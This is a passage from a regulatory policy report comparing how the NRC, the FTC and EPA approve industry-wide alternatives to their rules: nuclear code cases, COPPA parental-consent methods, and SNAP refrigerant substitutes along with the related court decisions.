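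When a code case is revised for reasons other than a safety problem, an owner already using it may keep using the old version until the plant's current inspection interval ends. Under the 2022 rule, these intervals lasted ten years. The agency says it has a separate process for revisions prompted by a safety problem, so owners cannot automatically keep using the old version in those cases.

### Asking for one plant

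An owner who can't wait for the next list may apply under paragraph (z) of the same regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(z). It lets the NRC authorize an alternative to most of the section's requirements. The owner has to satisfy one of two tests:

1. The alternative would provide an acceptable level of quality and safety.
2. Compliance would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety.

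Suppose the code requires an X-ray of a pipe weld and the owner wants to use ultrasound instead. Under the first test, the owner would have to show that ultrasound finds the relevant flaws well enough. Under the second, the owner might show that an X-ray would require draining the pipe and exposing workers to radiation, and would reveal little that ultrasound had missed.

A proposal that passes the first test is an approved alternative in the sense used earlier. The second test is closer to a waiver, because the owner can pass it with a measure that is not quite as good as what the code requires. Neither test strictly requires equivalence. "Acceptable" has no stated comparator, so the staff have to decide what is good enough. The NRC makes a stronger claim about the code cases on its lists, saying they provide "an equivalent level of safety" to the code.

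The two routes also differ in who may rely on the result. An authorization under paragraph (z) covers only the plant that applied. The owner of an identical pipe at another plant has to make a separate request, though it can cite the first one as an example. Every licensed plant may use a code case on an incorporated list, and so may applicants for construction permits, operating licences, design certifications and several other approvals. Publishing lists saves the NRC money because it doesn't have to answer the same question again for each plant.

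Owners can use the plant-specific route for a case that the NRC has not yet considered or has listed in Guide 1.193. They also need it to keep using an annulled case after their inspection interval has ended, or to depart from the terms of an accepted case.

Until 2014, the NRC could authorize alternatives to the code but had no provision for authorizing alternatives to the code cases it had accepted. Raymond West petitioned the agency in December 2007 to add one. The NRC granted his request in the same rule that approved the 2014 lists, and the change took effect in December 2014, seven years after the petition.

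### The 2025 rule for cases without conditions

In November 2021 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told their staff to streamline rulemaking under 10 CFR 50.55a. The result was the NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025), published on 26 September. It created Guide 1.262, a list of cases that the NRC accepts without conditions and considers uncontroversial. The first version has 20 cases, of which 14 concern inspection and repair. Their subjects include underwater welding, the temporary acceptance of flaws in pipes and the certification of ultrasonic examiners by outside organisations.

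The NRC used direct final rulemaking, the fast procedure for unopposed changes. It published the final rule with an effective date four months later and a comment deadline after two months. On the same day, it published an identical proposed rule as a fallback. If the NRC had received a serious objection, it would have withdrawn the final rule and treated the objection as a comment on the proposed one. Code cases that may be controversial or that need conditions still go through a proposed rule and then a final one.

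The NRC did not prepare the usual regulatory analysis, because it was adding no conditions to what ASME had approved. The White House office that reviews significant rules decided that this rule was not significant. The rule took four months from proposal to taking effect, compared with more than 17 months for the 2014 lists. But as N-939 shows, the new procedure does not shorten the time that staff spend on a case before anything is published.

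The NRC has made it harder for one objector to block such a rule, because only a "significant adverse comment" stops it. This is roughly a comment that gives a reason serious enough to need a substantive answer, or that shows the rule would not work without a change. The agency received four comments, one from a group called the Citizens Rulemaking Alliance, one from a named individual and two from anonymous writers. It found that none qualified, and the rule took effect on schedule.

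This makes the procedure much more dependable for the industry, but it also leaves the agency to judge whether an objection to its own rule is significant. In its notice on the four comments, the NRC mostly repeated the criteria and said the comments did not meet them. It didn't summarise the comments, although anyone can look them up in the public docket. It added some explanation of how its staff review code cases at ASME and how it inspects the plants that use them, which suggests that at least one commenter had doubts about this oversight.

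ASME normally sells its codes, but at the NRC's request it put the boiler code cases on a website where commenters and anyone else could read them for a limited time. The agency thought people needed to see the cases to understand what the rule would approve.

### The 2026 licensing proposals

In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review and rewrite its regulations wholesale. In July 2026, the NRC proposed its main response on reactor licensing, a rule of more than 550 pages titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

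The proposal would extend the plant-specific route in paragraph (z) to all of 10 CFR 50.55a. It currently covers only the requirements in paragraphs (b) to (h). The extension would include paragraph (a), which lists the editions and guides the NRC has incorporated. Both tests would stay the same. The NRC argues that the tests are well understood and would give consistent results, and that owners would no longer need an exemption for matters paragraph (z) does not now cover.

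None of the proposal's major provisions changes the lists of code cases. The NRC still uses ordinary notice and comment for new editions of the code itself. In February 2026 it proposed to incorporate ASME's 2023 edition, more than two years after that edition's date. It did not wait for the wider overhaul because the rule was already in progress and would reduce regulation, but it warned that the overhaul might revise the same part of its rules again (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

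Other parts of the July proposal would extend the idea behind paragraph (z) well beyond engineering codes. A new section, 10 CFR 50.220, would let owners and applicants propose their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. Another change would let them depart from the NRC's general design criteria for reactors without an exemption. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, notes that reducing or eliminating exemptions is a recurring theme.

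In this report's terms, the NRC would be turning waivers into approved alternatives. The effect depends on what evidence the staff ask for. An owner might have to prove as much as before, or the new label might make a departure from the rules seem routine and draw less scrutiny.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reported that officials said in March they were on target to have the rules under the executive order ready by its 23 November deadline.

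## The Federal Trade Commission's approval of new ways to obtain parental consent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can approve new ways for a website or app to check that the person agreeing to the collection of a child's data is the child's parent. It can approve a method for the whole industry without a rulemaking, whereas the NRC has needed one since 2003 for every update to its industry-wide lists of code cases.

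Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the FTC issued a rule under it in 1999, according to the law firm McDermott's briefing *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement to provide enforcement discretion*. The rule covers operators of sites and apps directed to children under 13, and other operators who know they are collecting data from children under 13. Operators must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before they collect the data.

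### A test, a list and an optional approval

Under the rule's general test, a method must be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology", to ensure that the person giving consent is the child's parent. The rule also lists methods that pass. For example, a parent can sign and return a printed form, pay with a card that notifies the account holder of each transaction, or supply a Social Security number for checking. An operator can also check a parent's government identity document against a database, if it deletes the document's details promptly afterwards.

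The list was never exhaustive, and in 2013 the FTC added a voluntary procedure for approving other methods. Anyone may file a request with a detailed description of the method and an analysis of how it meets the test. According to CustomsMobile's *Voluntary Commission approval processes*, a copy of the regulation, the FTC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, takes public comments, and must issue a written decision within 120 days of the filing. The commissioners decide by vote. On one application, the FTC asked the public whether the list already covered the method, whether the method met the test, and whether its benefits outweighed any risk to people's information.

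The FTC tells companies that they may use an unlisted method without approval, and that some apply because they want to be sure their method meets the standard. In the lock example, the equivalent would be a rule that accepts any "reasonably secure" lock. A pharmacy could fit the fingerprint lock at once and take the risk that an inspector would later decide it wasn't reasonably secure.

The FTC's approvals are probably easier to defend than the NRC's old footnote, because the rule already allows any method that meets its test, and an approval confirms that a particular method meets it. The public can also comment before the FTC decides.

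### Seven decisions

The FTC decided seven applications between 2013 and March 2024 and approved two.

| Applicant | Method | Filed | Decided | Days | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertID | Confirmation by friends on a social network | 1 July 2013 | 12 Nov 2013 | 134 | 6 | Refused |
| Imperium | Questions about the parent's own history | 13 Aug 2013 | 23 Dec 2013 | 132 | 5 | Approved |
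| iVeriFly | Social Security number and questions | 28 Oct 2013 | 24 Feb 2014 | 119 | 1 | Approval unnecessary |
| AgeCheq | Payment or signed form | 25 July 2014 | 21 Nov 2014 | 119 | 13 | Refused as already listed |
| AgeCheq | Form signed on a mobile device | 1 Oct 2014 | 27 Jan 2015 | 118 | 4 | Refused |
| Riyo | Face matched to photo identification | 1 July 2015 | 18 Nov 2015 | 140 | 4 | Approved |
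| ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome | Facial age estimation | 2 June 2023 | 29 Mar 2024 | 301 | 354 | Refused without prejudice |

The FTC met its 120-day limit three times. It would also have answered AssertID and Imperium in time if a government shutdown had not closed it for 16 days in October 2013. Applicants can wait longer than 120 days, though, because staff may want changes before the count begins. Imperium first applied on 1 July 2013 and revised its application twice, so it waited nearly six months in total. Most applicants still got an answer much sooner than the year ASME typically takes over a code case.

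### AssertID and Imperium: evidence from the market

AssertID wanted to ask a parent's friends on a social network to confirm the parent's identity and relationship to the child. A parent would pass with enough confirmations and a high enough "trust score".

The FTC voted 4-0 to reject AssertID's consent method, IAPP's *FTC Denies Company's Consent Method* reported. AssertID had cited articles on social networks and trust, but the FTC found in *AssertID, Inc.'s Proposed Verifiable Parental Consent Method Application* (2013) that none supported the claim that its method worked. Most were older than the network AssertID planned to use. No study showed how many friends or what score would be enough, and a limited beta test did not show how the method would perform in ordinary use. Commenters noted that profiles are easy to invent. Facebook had estimated that about 83 million of its accounts,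 or 8.7%, were fake. Children under 13 had also lied about their ages to open accounts that could look credible. The FTC called approval "premature" and left room for more research.

Of the six applicants, only AssertID proposed checking the relationship between parent and child. The methods the FTC had already accepted mostly show that somebody is an adult, or has an adult's documents or card. AssertID's proposal dealt more directly than the other applicants' with what the rule asks for, which is evidence that the person consenting is the child's parent. The FTC rejected it because AssertID couldn't show that its check was reliable.

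Imperium's product first used an already listed method, checking the parent's Social Security number. If that failed, it asked multiple-choice questions whose answers would not be in a stolen wallet. The FTC approved these questions by four votes to none, about six weeks after it refused AssertID.

Here the evidence came from other industries, as banks and credit bureaus had used such questions for years. In its approval letter, *Imperium, LLC Proposed Verifiable Parental Consent Method Application* (2013), the FTC cited a market report in which 30% of financial institutions and 40% of mobile payment businesses used them. A council of US banking regulators, a standards consortium and the FTC itself had also recognised the technique.

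ZwillGen's *FTC Approves Knowledge-Based Authentication for COPPA Consent* (2014) infers that a successful application would need at least a record in the market and a good review from peers or a regulator. This favours techniques that companies already use for something else. A company with a truly new technique can legally use it without approval to build a record, but must first find customers willing to share the risk.

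The record from banking also has a gap. It shows that the questions keep out strangers, while a parent's own child may know where the family used to live and what car it drove. The FTC dealt with this through two conditions:

- The questions must change from one use to the next and offer enough answers to make a lucky guess unlikely.
- They must be hard enough that a child of 12 or under in the parent's household could not reasonably find out the answers.

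The FTC did not specify how many questions a test must have or how many possible answers each question must offer. A child guessing at random on four questions with five possible answers each would get everything right once in 625 attempts on average, which surely passes. With two questions and three answers each, the child would succeed once in nine attempts, which surely doesn't. An operator whose test falls between these has to judge for itself whether it is adequate.

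### iVeriFly and AgeCheq: methods already on the list

iVeriFly also combined Social Security numbers with questions, and it applied while Imperium's request was still pending. Two months after approving Imperium's method, the FTC told the company in *iVeriFly, Inc.'s Application for Approval as a COPPA Verifiable Consent Mechanism* (2014) that approval was "unnecessary", because its main methods were in the rule or recently approved. Imperium's approval had in effect decided iVeriFly's case.

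AgeCheq's first application relied on two listed methods, a financial transaction and a signed form. The company argued that the new part was a common platform on which a parent could deal with many apps. The FTC denied the application in *AgeCheq Inc.'s Application for Approval of Verifiable Parental Consent Method* (2014) but said AgeCheq could build the platform without approval. AgeCheq said in a press release that the response validated its technology.

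The FTC gave the two companies nearly the same answer, but in one letter it called the answer a denial. Both answers interpreted the existing list and added nothing to it. Counting approvals and refusals without reading the letters would therefore understate an applicant's chances. The FTC decided whether a new method met the test in only four of the seven applications, and it approved two of those four.

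AgeCheq's second application did propose a new method. A parent would enter a name, address, birth year and mobile number, receive a code on the phone, type it in and sign on the screen. The FTC objected in *AgeCheq Inc.'s Application for Approval of Verifiable Parental Consent Method* (2015) that this checks the device and not the person. A child could invent the details and receive the code on the phone they were using. In one survey, 19% of fourth and fifth graders, who are mostly nine to eleven years old, owned a smartphone.

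The FTC had a separate legal objection. At that time, the rule let an operator seeking consent collect only certain online contact details, which did not include a home address or mobile number. A better security check would not have resolved this objection, because the approval procedure lets the FTC accept a new method of consent only if the method complies with the rest of the rule.

Competitors were among the most active commenters. PRIVO, which offered its own consent system and ran a self-regulation programme approved by the FTC, commented on each of the first five applications. AssertID opposed Imperium's application. This arrangement is healthier than the one that hurt Hydrolevel, because the applicant can read a rival's arguments and the FTC has to decide in writing whether they are valid. PRIVO's point about forged details, for example, was correct whatever its motive.

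### Riyo: comparison with a listed method

Riyo's method had two steps. First, software examined a photograph of the parent's passport or driving licence for signs of forgery. The parent then took a picture of their own face. The software checked that the picture showed a live person and compared it with the document, and trained staff reviewed the match. Riyo would delete the identification information within five minutes.

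The general test does not specify a method for comparison, but in *Jest8 Limited's (Trading As Riyo) Application for Approval* (2015), the FTC compared Riyo's method with the listed method of checking identity documents against a database. Riyo's method tested whether the document was genuine but did not use a database. The FTC considered Riyo's method more rigorous overall because it also checked that the person at the camera was the person on the document.

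The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argued that facial recognition was unreliable and cited a government test. The FTC replied that the test had measured how well software finds one face among many, which is harder than comparing two pictures, and it approved only the comparison of two pictures. The group also argued that the method did not prove anyone was the child's parent. The FTC answered that it had addressed this concern in 2013, when it added identity documents to the list. Objectors will struggle to defeat a new method when the list already contains one with the same weakness.

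The commissioners again voted four to none. Their approval is less convenient for other companies than the one for Imperium, because it covers the method if "appropriately implemented as set forth above", and readers have to gather the conditions from five pages. Prompt deletion is clearly one of them. The FTC's press release also mentions encryption as a safeguard, but the letter does not.

### Facial age estimation: refused while a test was pending

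Nobody applied again until 2023, according to *COPPA*, an account by the law firm Perkins Coie. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which runs a self-regulation programme under COPPA, then applied with Yoti, an identity company, and SuperAwesome, which sold consent tools. Under their proposal, a parent would take a selfie, and Yoti's software would convert it into numbers and compare them with patterns from faces of known age. The operator would learn only whether the person appeared to be above a set age, and the image would be deleted immediately.

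The applicants reported more than 4.8 million such checks for parental consent in other countries. They said the system correctly estimates that someone is an adult 99.97% of the time. The percentage as stated leaves unclear how often the software mistakes a child for an adult, which is the more important figure for consent.

The FTC received 354 comments, compared with 33 on the six earlier applications combined. Opponents worried about privacy, accuracy and deepfakes, while supporters thought the method resembled those already approved and protected privacy well enough. In *FPF Submits Comments to the FTC* (2023), the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, said the technology might improve on existing methods and asked the FTC to make any approval depend on the applicants keeping their privacy and fairness safeguards in place.

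The FTC extended its deadline twice, to January and then to March 2024. Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, was testing Yoti's software. A week before the deadline, the applicants asked the FTC to wait another 90 days for the results. The FTC declined because it could not be sure that 90 days would be enough, and it refused the application without prejudice. It took no position on the merits and invited the group to file again, with a new round of comments (FTC, *Request from Entertainment Software Rating Board, Yoti Ltd., Yoti (USA) Inc*, 2024). The vote was four to none, according to Security Magazine.

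In a statement that appeared in GameSpot's *FTC Temporarily Denies ESRB Application For Face Scan Tech*, the ESRB complained that NIST expected to publish in April. Its frustration is understandable, because after 301 days the FTC had not told the applicants whether their method met the test, and a new application would restart the procedure. But the FTC had refused AssertID for lack of independent evidence, and it would have been odd to approve a better-known group shortly before such evidence arrived.

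### Does open use discourage applicants?

The FTC approves a method, not a company's product. It states in its letters that the applicant "or any other party" may use an approved method. Imperium paid to prepare an application and answer staff questions, and any rival could then use the same method on the same conditions. In principle this should discourage applications, because each company would rather let another one pay, which economists call free riding.

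The evidence for this theory is indirect. It fits the gap from 2015 to 2023, and the 2023 applicants applied together, which let them share the cost. But the gap may have other explanations, since approval is optional, most early applicants failed to get it, and demand may have been weak. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) wrote in a white paper that many parents give up before completing the consent process, and that cost and difficulty were leading many developers to abandon services for children. It proposed replacing the list of approved methods with a framework of criteria. Since the rule already had a general test, the proposal suggests that companies thought it was risky to use a method that wasn't on the list.

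Competitors may also use ASME's code cases, yet companies keep requesting them. A boiler maker can't put the Code stamp on a vessel made of an unlisted alloy without a case, whereas a website can use an unlisted consent method without the FTC's approval. The fact that FTC approval is optional therefore probably discourages applicants more than free riding does.

Most applicants sold consent services to other companies, so approval also gave them useful publicity that rivals couldn't copy. Imperium's *FTC Approves ChildGuardOnline's New Method for Parental Consent Verification* told customers that the approval, combined with the company's experience, made its product "the best choice available". SecureIDNews' *Feds approve facial recognition for online parental consent* reported that Riyo called its method the "only global, scalable, free-to-consumer COPPA solution".

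Applicants could also protect some of their know-how. Riyo (2015) asked for confidential treatment when it sent further information, and the public version of AgeCheq's *Application Pursuant to Section 312.12(a)* (2014) has redactions. A competitor learns which method is acceptable but does not get the software. However, commenters can't examine what the applicant has withheld.

### Codification in 2025

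In April 2025 the FTC published a broad set of amendments to the rule. They added both approved methods, Imperium's questions and Riyo's face match, to the list, with conditions close to those in the letters. The FTC had approved Imperium's method more than eleven years earlier and Riyo's more than nine years earlier.

The wait for codification did little harm, because any company could use the methods in the meantime. Codification mainly makes them easier to find and harder to remove, since the FTC would now have to amend the rule to take them off the list. The two approvals took 132 and 140 days, while the amendments followed six years of rulemaking, according to PPC Land's *FTC gives age verification tech a COPPA enforcement shield* (2026).

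Even a small change to a listed method needs the slow procedure. The list accepted card payments only "in connection with a monetary transaction", and the FTC proposed in 2024 to delete the word "monetary". It sought public comment on the deletion and discussed the responses in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the notice of the final amendments.

### The policy statement of February 2026

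Age checks can conflict with COPPA. A website for the general public may need a face scan or an identity document to find out which of its users are under 13. If a user turns out to be a child, the site has collected a child's data without a parent's consent. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, argued in January 2025 that the amendments should have made an exception for age checks.

On 25 February 2026 the FTC dealt with the problem by promising not to enforce. It announced that it would not act against sites for general or mixed audiences that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. Sites aimed primarily at children can't rely on the promise, because they should treat their users as under 13 anyway. Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology*, a law firm's summary, lists the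 conditions. An operator must:

- use the information only to determine age, and delete it promptly afterwards;
- share it only with third parties it has reasonable grounds to trust, and get written assurances from them;
- give parents and children clear notice, and keep the information reasonably secure;
- take reasonable steps to establish that the tool is likely to be reasonably accurate;
- comply with the rest of the COPPA rule.

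These conditions cover the handling of data in more detail than those in the approval letters do. Imperium's two conditions concerned only the quality of the questions, although the rule's general duties on data applied to anyone who used them.

Before approving a consent method, the FTC itself examines the evidence of its accuracy. Under the policy statement, each operator judges whether its own tool is accurate enough, and the FTC reviews that judgment only if it later investigates. In 2024 the FTC would not approve Yoti's age estimation for use on parents before it had seen NIST's results. Two years later, the policy statement covered age-estimation tools in general, as well as tools that verify age, and the faces that estimation tools scan may be children's. The purposes are different, and a site that learns a user's age can protect a child better, but the FTC clearly scrutinizes these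 tools less in advance.

The public also had less opportunity to object to the policy statement. When a company applies for approval, the FTC publishes the application in the Federal Register, and commenters can object to it before the vote. The policy statement followed a full-day workshop on 28 January, at which Ferguson said that a statement was coming. The commissioners adopted it four weeks later by two votes to none. The FTC published what it promised and the conditions, but it had no applicant's evidence to publish and no commenters to answer by name.

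The statement protects an operator less than an approval does. It creates no rights, and the FTC may still investigate and sue in individual cases. McDermott adds that the statement does not restrict state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA. The staff of the US securities regulator make similar promises to single companies in no-action letters, but the FTC made this promise to a large part of the internet at once.

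The FTC has said that it intends to review the rule to address age verification. The statement in which it promised not to enforce remains in effect until the FTC publishes final amendments or withdraws it. If the review takes as long as the last one, operators could still be relying on that promise until about 2032.

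## The Environmental Protection Agency's list of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US pollution regulator, decides which chemicals companies may use to replace those that damage the ozone layer. If it accepts a chemical without restrictions, it publishes the decision with immediate effect, without first asking for comments. If it wants to restrict or prohibit a chemical, it goes through notice and comment. The NRC and the FTC both take comments before they approve a measure for a whole industry, so the EPA accepts unrestricted substitutes with less procedure than either agency uses for those approvals.

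Refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and fire extinguishers once depended on chlorofluorocarbons and related compounds, which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Section 612 of the Clean Air Act is meant to keep companies from replacing these chemicals with substitutes that do other kinds of harm, such as gases that poison workers or catch fire. EPA set up the Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP) programme by rule in 1994 to carry out section 612. By November 2025 it had issued 26 more final rules and 39 notices under the programme, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2025), a proposed rule.

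### Ninety days' notice

A maker must notify EPA at least 90 days before it begins to sell a substitute and submit its unpublished health and safety studies. The 90 days start only when EPA judges the data adequate, and EPA can suspend or extend the period to get more data. If the period ends before EPA has decided, the maker may start selling, according to eCFR's online copy of the regulation, *Agency review of SNAP submissions*. A similar rule for locks would let pharmacies fit the fingerprint lock once the 90 days ended without a decision, until the committee banned it.

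EPA puts each substitute in one of five classes, separately for each use.

| Class | Who may use the substitute | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Anyone, for the listed use | Notice, without prior comment |
| Acceptable subject to use conditions | Anyone who follows the conditions | Rulemaking |
| Acceptable subject to narrowed use limits | Users who establish that other alternatives are not technically feasible, and keep records of this | Rulemaking |
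| Unacceptable | Nobody, for the listed use | Rulemaking |
| Pending | Anyone, once the 90 days have passed | No decision yet |

EPA's *SNAP Program Chronology*, which runs to 2008, shows that each notice took effect on the day EPA published it. Final rules usually took effect a month or two after publication, and EPA often published them a year or more after proposing them. The rule on n-propyl bromide, a solvent, was especially slow. EPA gave advance notice in February 1999, proposed the rule in June 2003 and finalized the part on cleaning in May 2007. On the same day, it published a new proposal for adhesives, coatings and aerosols.

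EPA can move faster against a dangerous substitute. In January 1999 it prohibited MT-31, a refrigerant blend, because one ingredient was too toxic (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 1999). It used an interim final rule, which took effect the day it was published.

Unrestricted acceptances can also take months. EPA issued four in Determination 39, in December 2024, seven to sixteen months after receiving the submissions.

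### Comparing risks

EPA compares a new substitute with the other substitutes that are, or could become, available for the same use. It considers atmospheric effects; risks to the general population, ecosystems, workers and consumers; flammability; and cost and availability. The regulation does not weight these criteria, so EPA has to judge how much extra flammability is worth a given reduction in warming. The agency plans to revisit the criteria in a later rulemaking, particularly the one on atmospheric effects.

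EPA must also decide how much riskier than the alternatives a substitute may be, and two of its fact sheets describe the law differently on this point. *Final Rule 21*, which covers a 2016 rule, states that EPA must prohibit a substitute if available alternatives pose less overall risk. *SNAP Determination of Acceptability (Notice 39)* states that EPA must accept a substitute that does not present a "significantly greater risk" than the alternatives. A slightly riskier substitute would fail the first test and pass the second. The first test is closer to the wording of section 612, which refers to an alternative that "reduces the overall risk", but EPA's guiding principles since 1994 have followed the second and include not restricting a substitute that is only marginally riskier.

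R-471A, a blend that supermarkets can use in their existing refrigeration systems, passed either way. EPA received the submission in September 2023. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2024), the notice that contains Determination 39, discusses the blend's risks one by one.

Global warming potential measures how much heat a gas traps over 100 years compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. For a blend, EPA weights each ingredient's figure by its share of the mass. R-471A consists of 78.7% of a gas with a potential of 1, 17.0% of a gas with 26 and 4.3% of a gas with 3,220:

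0.787 × 1 + 0.170 × 26 + 0.043 × 3,220 ≈ 144

R-471A's smallest ingredient accounts for about 96% of the blend's global warming potential. The eight listed substitutes that EPA names for refitting supermarket systems have higher potentials, between 601 and 2,107. R-471A does no damage to the ozone layer, and the listed substitutes do almost none.

The main ingredient of R-471A can burn, but the blend does not spread a flame in standard tests. Testers also try the most flammable mixture that could leave the factory and the most flammable one that could result from a leak, since some ingredients may escape faster than others. Neither mixture burned. ASHRAE, a society of refrigeration and air-conditioning engineers, put R-471A in class 1, its lowest flammability class.

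For toxicity, ASHRAE set an exposure limit of 710 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour working day. EPA "anticipates" that users will stay within such limits by following the safety data sheet and industry standards, and it judged the risk comparable to or lower than that of other substitutes. EPA puts such advice in the listing's "Further Information" column, which is not binding under section 612, though other laws may make parts of it compulsory. To enforce the advice through the listing, EPA would have to turn it into use conditions through a rulemaking.

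EPA also accepted R-471A for refitting industrial process refrigeration. Two listed alternatives for that use have far lower warming potentials, 1 for carbon dioxide and 3 for propane. Neither suits every old system, because carbon dioxide needs high-pressure equipment and propane is highly flammable.

In the same notice, EPA accepted R-513A for new self-contained air conditioners, a category that includes window units, even though it has a warming potential of 630 and five substitutes already listed for this use have potentials between 3 and 470. Unlike some of the five, R-513A doesn't burn. EPA's main argument was that companies would probably use it only where nothing else worked, for example in portable machines that must cool parked aircraft in great heat and humidity.

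That prediction is reasonable, because most other air conditioners would need extensive redesign to use R-513A. But the listing does not confine R-513A to those machines. EPA could have confined it with a narrowed use limit, which would have made users establish that the alternatives were not feasible, but imposing one would have required a rulemaking. Since accepting a substitute without restrictions takes a simpler procedure, EPA has a reason to leave out limits even where they would be appropriate.

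### Proposed Rule 27

In Determination 39, EPA also accepted the blend R-480A for refitting cold storage warehouses, refrigerated transport and three other kinds of equipment, about seven months after the submission. EPA wanted to set conditions on the blend's use in vehicle air conditioning, so it included that use in proposed Rule 27 in November 2025. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early October 2026, almost eleven months later.

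Rule 27 would also list three flammable refrigerants for air conditioners and heat pumps in homes and small businesses. Makers could use them only in new equipment designed for them, with warning labels and red markings on hoses and pipes. EPA proposed two alternative conditions for the equipment's safety and asked for comments on both. Under one, equipment would have to meet a particular edition of a standard from UL, a private safety organisation. Under the other, a recognised testing laboratory would have to certify the equipment to an industry consensus standard.

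A condition that names one edition of a standard goes out of date, as the NRC's lists do. In December 2016, EPA tied the use of propane in water coolers to the seventh edition of a UL standard. UL published the eighth edition less than four months later, but EPA didn't propose adopting it until more than eight years after that, in *Proposed Rule 27* (2026). Certification by laboratories might avoid this problem if the final text doesn't tie the laboratories to one edition.

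The comments have already improved the proposal. EPA had proposed three refrigerants for refitting the air conditioning in heavy-duty pickup trucks and vans, and commenters pointed out that it had left out a fourth, HFO-1234yf. EPA agreed, and its April supplement, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2026), added the refrigerant and opened a new comment period until 6 May. The supplement also corrected EPA's mistake about which vans could use one of the other three. When EPA issues a notice instead, it can find such mistakes only after the decision has taken effect. It corrected Notices 14 and 17, each within four months.

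### Who can object to an acceptance

EPA gave its legal reason for the two procedures in the preamble to the 1994 rule. An unrestricted acceptance imposes no sanction and does not take away anyone's existing freedom to use a chemical, so in EPA's view it needs no rulemaking. Restrictions and prohibitions limit what people may do, so EPA lets people comment before it adopts them.

This is sound for the regulated companies. They may sell an unlisted substitute after the 90 days, so an acceptance hardly changes their legal position. The NRC's footnote was different, because the lists it referred to let plant owners depart from a binding code. EPA does need a rule to take a substitute off the unacceptable list, because doing so lifts a ban.

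The argument leaves out everyone else. A mechanic may breathe the gas, a leak may harm people in the building, and warming affects the public. A company that has invested in a cleaner refrigerant may lose sales to a cheaper one. None of them has a formal chance to comment before EPA accepts a substitute. EPA could answer that the substitute might have gone on sale anyway, but buyers probably trust a listed chemical more than a pending one.

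Under the Clean Air Act, an objector generally has 60 days to ask a federal court to review the decision. Anyone can also petition EPA to restrict or prohibit a listed substitute, using the procedure in eCFR's *Petitions*. EPA must answer within 90 days of receiving a complete petition and publish its reasons if it refuses.

Petitions give outsiders a real but slow remedy. The petitioner has to supply adequate data, while the maker knows the chemical best and can keep some of its file confidential. If EPA agrees, it still has to complete a rulemaking, and companies can keep using the substitute in the meantime. In 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and others petitioned EPA to remove the refrigerant HFC-134a from the acceptable list for new cars. EPA did so in 2015, effective from model year 2021.

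### Mexichem v. EPA: companies that have already switched

HFC-134a is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), one of a family of gases that many companies had adopted with EPA's approval. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2015 EPA had concluded that better alternatives existed, and its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) moved some HFCs to the unacceptable list for uses such as aerosols, vehicle air conditioning, retail refrigeration and foam. Two chemical makers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued.

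Section 612 makes it unlawful to "replace" an ozone-depleting substance with a prohibited substitute. EPA argued that a company replaces the old substance every time it uses the new one. In *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reading two to one. Judge Kavanaugh's opinion said that replacement happens once, just as President Obama replaced President Bush at noon on 20 January 2009 and not again each time he walked into the Oval Office. A company that had already switched to an HFC had no ozone-depleting substance left to replace, so EPA could not use section 612 to make it switch again.

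The court did uphold EPA's decision to move the HFCs from one list to the other, so a company still using an ozone-depleting substance could no longer switch to those HFCs for the affected uses. It also allowed EPA to consider whether it could retroactively disapprove a company's original switch. Judge Wilkins, dissenting in part, thought "replace" was ambiguous and EPA's reading was reasonable.

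The regulation already allowed users to petition to keep using a prohibited substitute, partly because they had relied on the earlier listing. Under Mexichem, users who have finished switching to the substitute don't need to petition. The lack of comments before an acceptance is therefore more serious, because if evidence of harm emerges later, EPA can use section 612 to stop new users but may not be able to stop existing ones. Companies also gain by switching early, before EPA can withdraw its acceptance.

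### NRDC v. Wheeler: suspending a prohibition

EPA responded to the Mexichem decision in April 2018 with guidance that suspended the 2015 prohibitions on HFCs entirely until it could write a new rule. It explained that the 2015 rule did not distinguish between companies that had switched and companies that hadn't. The guidance therefore also freed the companies that the court had left subject to the prohibitions. EPA issued it without taking comments, and NRDC and a group of states sued.

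In *NRDC v. Wheeler* (2020), the same court struck down the guidance, again by two votes to one. EPA had presented the guidance as carrying out *Mexichem*, but *Mexichem* had removed only part of the prohibition, and EPA had lifted the rest. The majority held that lifting the rest changed the law and therefore required notice and comment.

The suspension lifted a ban, which an ordinary acceptance does not do. That made it harder to exempt from rulemaking, even though it imposed no sanction and took away nobody's freedom to use a chemical, which were EPA's grounds for exemption in 1994. EPA's quick procedure is legally secure mainly because unlisted substitutes may go on sale after 90 days, so accepting one lifts no ban. An agency whose rules forbid everything not on its list would run a much greater legal risk by copying the procedure.

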